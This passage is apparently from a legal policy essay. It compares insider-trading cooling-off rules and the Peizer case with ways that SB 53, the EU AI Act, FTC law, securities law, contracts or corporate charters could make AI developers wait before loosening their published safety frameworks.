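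Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, thinks the same facts are unlikely to recur now that directors and officers must wait 90 days. This is clearly right about the second plan, under which Peizer could not have sold before 11 November, but less clear about the first. Ninety days from 10 May ended on 8 August, and even if Ontrak had filed its quarterly report on the last permitted day, the wait would have ended by 18 August, a day before the announcement. Peizer would have sold at about $20 a share instead of $32, but the price then fell below $12. On 585,000 shares, he could still have avoided a loss of about $5 million if he had found enough buyers in time. The delay would have reduced his gain, but only the ban on trading with inside information made the whole sale unlawful.

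### State and European AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a safety framework binding. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power must publish a framework and comply with it. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its framework. It can also penalize materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

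SB 53 does not delay changes to a developer's safety framework. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. In the biology example, a developer that raised its threshold on 5 June would have until 5 July to publish the new text, which is four days after the planned launch. Anthropic's promise to publish each new version by its effective date is stricter. A developer can also choose which document the law binds it to by writing a separate compliance framework, as Anthropic has.

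New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations, but the act does not make a developer wait before using a looser framework. Illinois' SB 315 also concerns frontier developers, and any duty it imposes to comply with a published framework would have the same gap unless the old framework stayed in force for some time after a change.

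The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. A developer could follow its framework and still break the law. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write a framework, implement it and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it. The developer has already decided on the update by then, and the code does not require it to wait before putting the update into effect.

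European fines are much larger than California's. The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can do so for misleading answers to its requests for information. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion, and 3% of that alone is about $1 billion.

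### Deceptive business practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A developer that advertised its safety framework to businesses while ignoring it could well be liable.

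An honest announcement of a looser framework is harder to challenge legally, but there is a partial precedent for doing so. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The agency considered it unfair to apply the new policy to information that customers had supplied under the old one, and the company settled. Those customers had already handed over something valuable in reliance on the promise. A business that bought access to one model has a weaker complaint when the developer launches a different model under looser rules, though its case would be better if it had signed a long contract because of the framework.

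The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The order could include a waiting period, but only for a developer the agency had already caught misleading people.

### Developers with public shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI remains private and has ruled out a listing this year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

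The SEC's rule on trading plans now applies to Anthropic's directors and officers when they sell their shares, but not to the company's safety framework. Suppose the developer in the biology example is listed, and one of its officers learns on 3 June that the new model scored 58%. If investors expect a July launch, the score may well be material nonpublic information. If she signs a trading plan on 4 June, she cannot sell under it before 2 September, and she cannot honestly certify that she knows nothing material. The company, however, can raise the threshold on 5 June and rely on the new figure that afternoon.

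Securities fraud law covers what a developer tells investors about safety. Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to a reasonable investor. It applies to private share sales too, so OpenAI's investors already have this protection. Shareholders who sue under it must show that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. For the registration statement a company files before listing, the company can be liable for a material falsehood even if nobody intended to deceive.

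CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Given these warnings, an investor could hardly claim the company had promised never to loosen its policy. But a company can mislead investors if it describes a danger as possible when it knows the danger has already occurred, for instance by warning that it might miss a safety requirement when it has just missed one.

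Investors also have little reason to sue over a change that makes them money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. A shareholder who believes that may welcome a looser threshold. If the share price rises, shareholders have no loss to recover, even if the launch endangers other people.

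The table compares these laws as they apply to a safety framework.

| Law | False statement | Breach of the published framework | Badly timed change | Wait before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Penalized if material | Penalized | Not penalized as such | None |
| EU AI Act | Penalized if it misleads the regulator | Penalized if it also breaches the duty to control risks | Not penalized as such | None |
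| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unlawful if likely to mislead customers | Unlawful if it makes a claim to customers misleading | Possibly unlawful if customers relied on the old text | None |
| Securities fraud law | Unlawful if it misleads investors | Unlawful if the company misleads investors about it | Not unlawful if the company is honest about it | None |

### A statutory duty to wait

The simplest way to create a waiting period would be to amend SB 53 so that a developer's old framework stays in force for 90 days after it publishes a looser one. Developers must already comply with their frameworks, so a launch under the looser version during those 90 days would be a breach like any other. For a public launch, the attorney general would need the dates of publication and launch, the old framework, and evidence that the model failed to meet it. The dates and the old framework are public,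 but evidence of the failure, and anything about a model in internal use, would have to come from the company's records or from an employee.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's anonymous internal channel for reporting possible violations of its policy. A report made there helps the attorney general only if someone passes it on, so the statute would need to give the state access to test results and records of model use as well as the published framework.

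The penalty would also have to be larger. In the earlier example, each day's delay costs the developer $1 million and a 90-day wait delays the launch by 64 days, so waiting costs $64 million. If the fine for a violation were $1 million, the developer would do better to launch without waiting and pay it. A court order stopping the launch would prevent this, as would a daily penalty that exceeded the gain from launching early.

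### A defence for developers that wait

To copy the SEC more closely, a legislature would first have to create an offence, such as knowingly loosening a framework that was about to restrict a model. It could then give a defence to any developer that published the change, disclosed what it knew about unreleased models, and waited 90 days.

Making the waiting period a condition of a legal defence would leave developers freer than a flat duty to wait. A developer that found a genuine mistake could correct it at once, accept that it had no defence, and rely on having no model near the threshold. A developer with a model about to launch would risk much more by doing the same. If the attorney general sued, the state would have to prove what the developer knew, while a developer that had waited could answer with two dates and its disclosure.

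Proving what someone knew takes a lot of evidence. Prosecutors in the Peizer case had the negotiator's account of the phone call, warnings from brokers, text messages to friends and family, and forms Peizer had signed, and they still needed a ten-day trial. An AI regulator would need test logs, launch schedules and the messages of the people who drafted the amendment.

Legislators would make a mistake if they instead offered the defence against lawsuits over harm that a model causes. Waiting 90 days doesn't make a model safer, and an injured person has just as much reason to sue if the developer gave notice of its weaker safeguards.

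The EU's code of practice is a more promising place to start. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it controls systemic risks. The code therefore works somewhat like the SEC's defence, because an enforceable duty backs it. If the code included a waiting period, a developer that declined to wait would have to persuade the AI Office that its looser framework was adequate from the first day. The AI Office would need the evaluations behind the change as well as the dates.

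### A binding contract or charter

Private agreements can impose a delay without new legislation. As part of Anthropic's listing, most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders agreed not to sell for up to 365. Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could still sell 10% of their shares on the first day. The banks that manage a listing can usually release shareholders from such agreements early.

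A hospital group or government department that buys access to a model could likewise require the developer to wait 90 days after publishing a looser threshold before relying on it. The customer could sue or cancel if the developer broke this term, and the contract could let the customer's auditors inspect test results. But a customer that badly wanted the new model might waive the delay, and the public could not object. Developers could also look for customers who didn't ask for the term, as Peizer looked for a broker with no cooling-off period, though a large government buyer would be harder to avoid.

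A term in the company's charter would protect more than one customer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. But a court would seldom overrule directors who had weighed both interests and decided to loosen a threshold.

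If the charter instead stated that no loosening could take effect for 90 days, shareholders would have a much clearer breach to point to. They could ask to inspect company records to find out when the company first used the new text. But the people the term restrained might be able to remove it. One share held jointly by Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A charter term would therefore be much stronger if repealing it required the consent of a body that the founders and employees could not overrule.

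### What a false certificate would add

Peizer repeatedly signed false statements. Prosecutors listed two each to his company, Ontrak, his broker, the SEC and the market. According to Troutman (2025), his lawyers argued that he had disclosed his plans to Ontrak and that its insider trading compliance officer had approved them. The Justice Department replied that he got this approval by falsely certifying that he had no inside information. The signed certification undermined his claim that he had relied on the company's approval, and it gave the jury a dated statement to compare with what the negotiator had just told him.

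When the SEC proposed a certificate for directors and officers, it said the certificate would not be a separate basis for liability under the insider trading rule. An executive who signs a false one loses her defence, and the certificate helps to prove what she knew, but any punishment is for insider trading itself. An AI developer's certificate would need its own penalty. SB 53 may already provide one, since a false public claim that no unreleased model would benefit from a looser threshold is arguably a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. If an officer knowingly made the same claim in a filing to a federal agency, she could be prosecuted for making a false statement. Peizer's SEC forms carried a warning about that offence.

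In the biology example, an investigator would compare the test record of 3 June with the certificate of 5 June. If the certificate said that no unreleased model would benefit, the 58% score would show that it was false, whatever the developer's reason for raising the threshold. The investigator would still have to show that the officer knew the score. A rule could make this easier by requiring the head of testing to send the officer every relevant result before she signed, and requiring the officer to list any tests the company had postponed.
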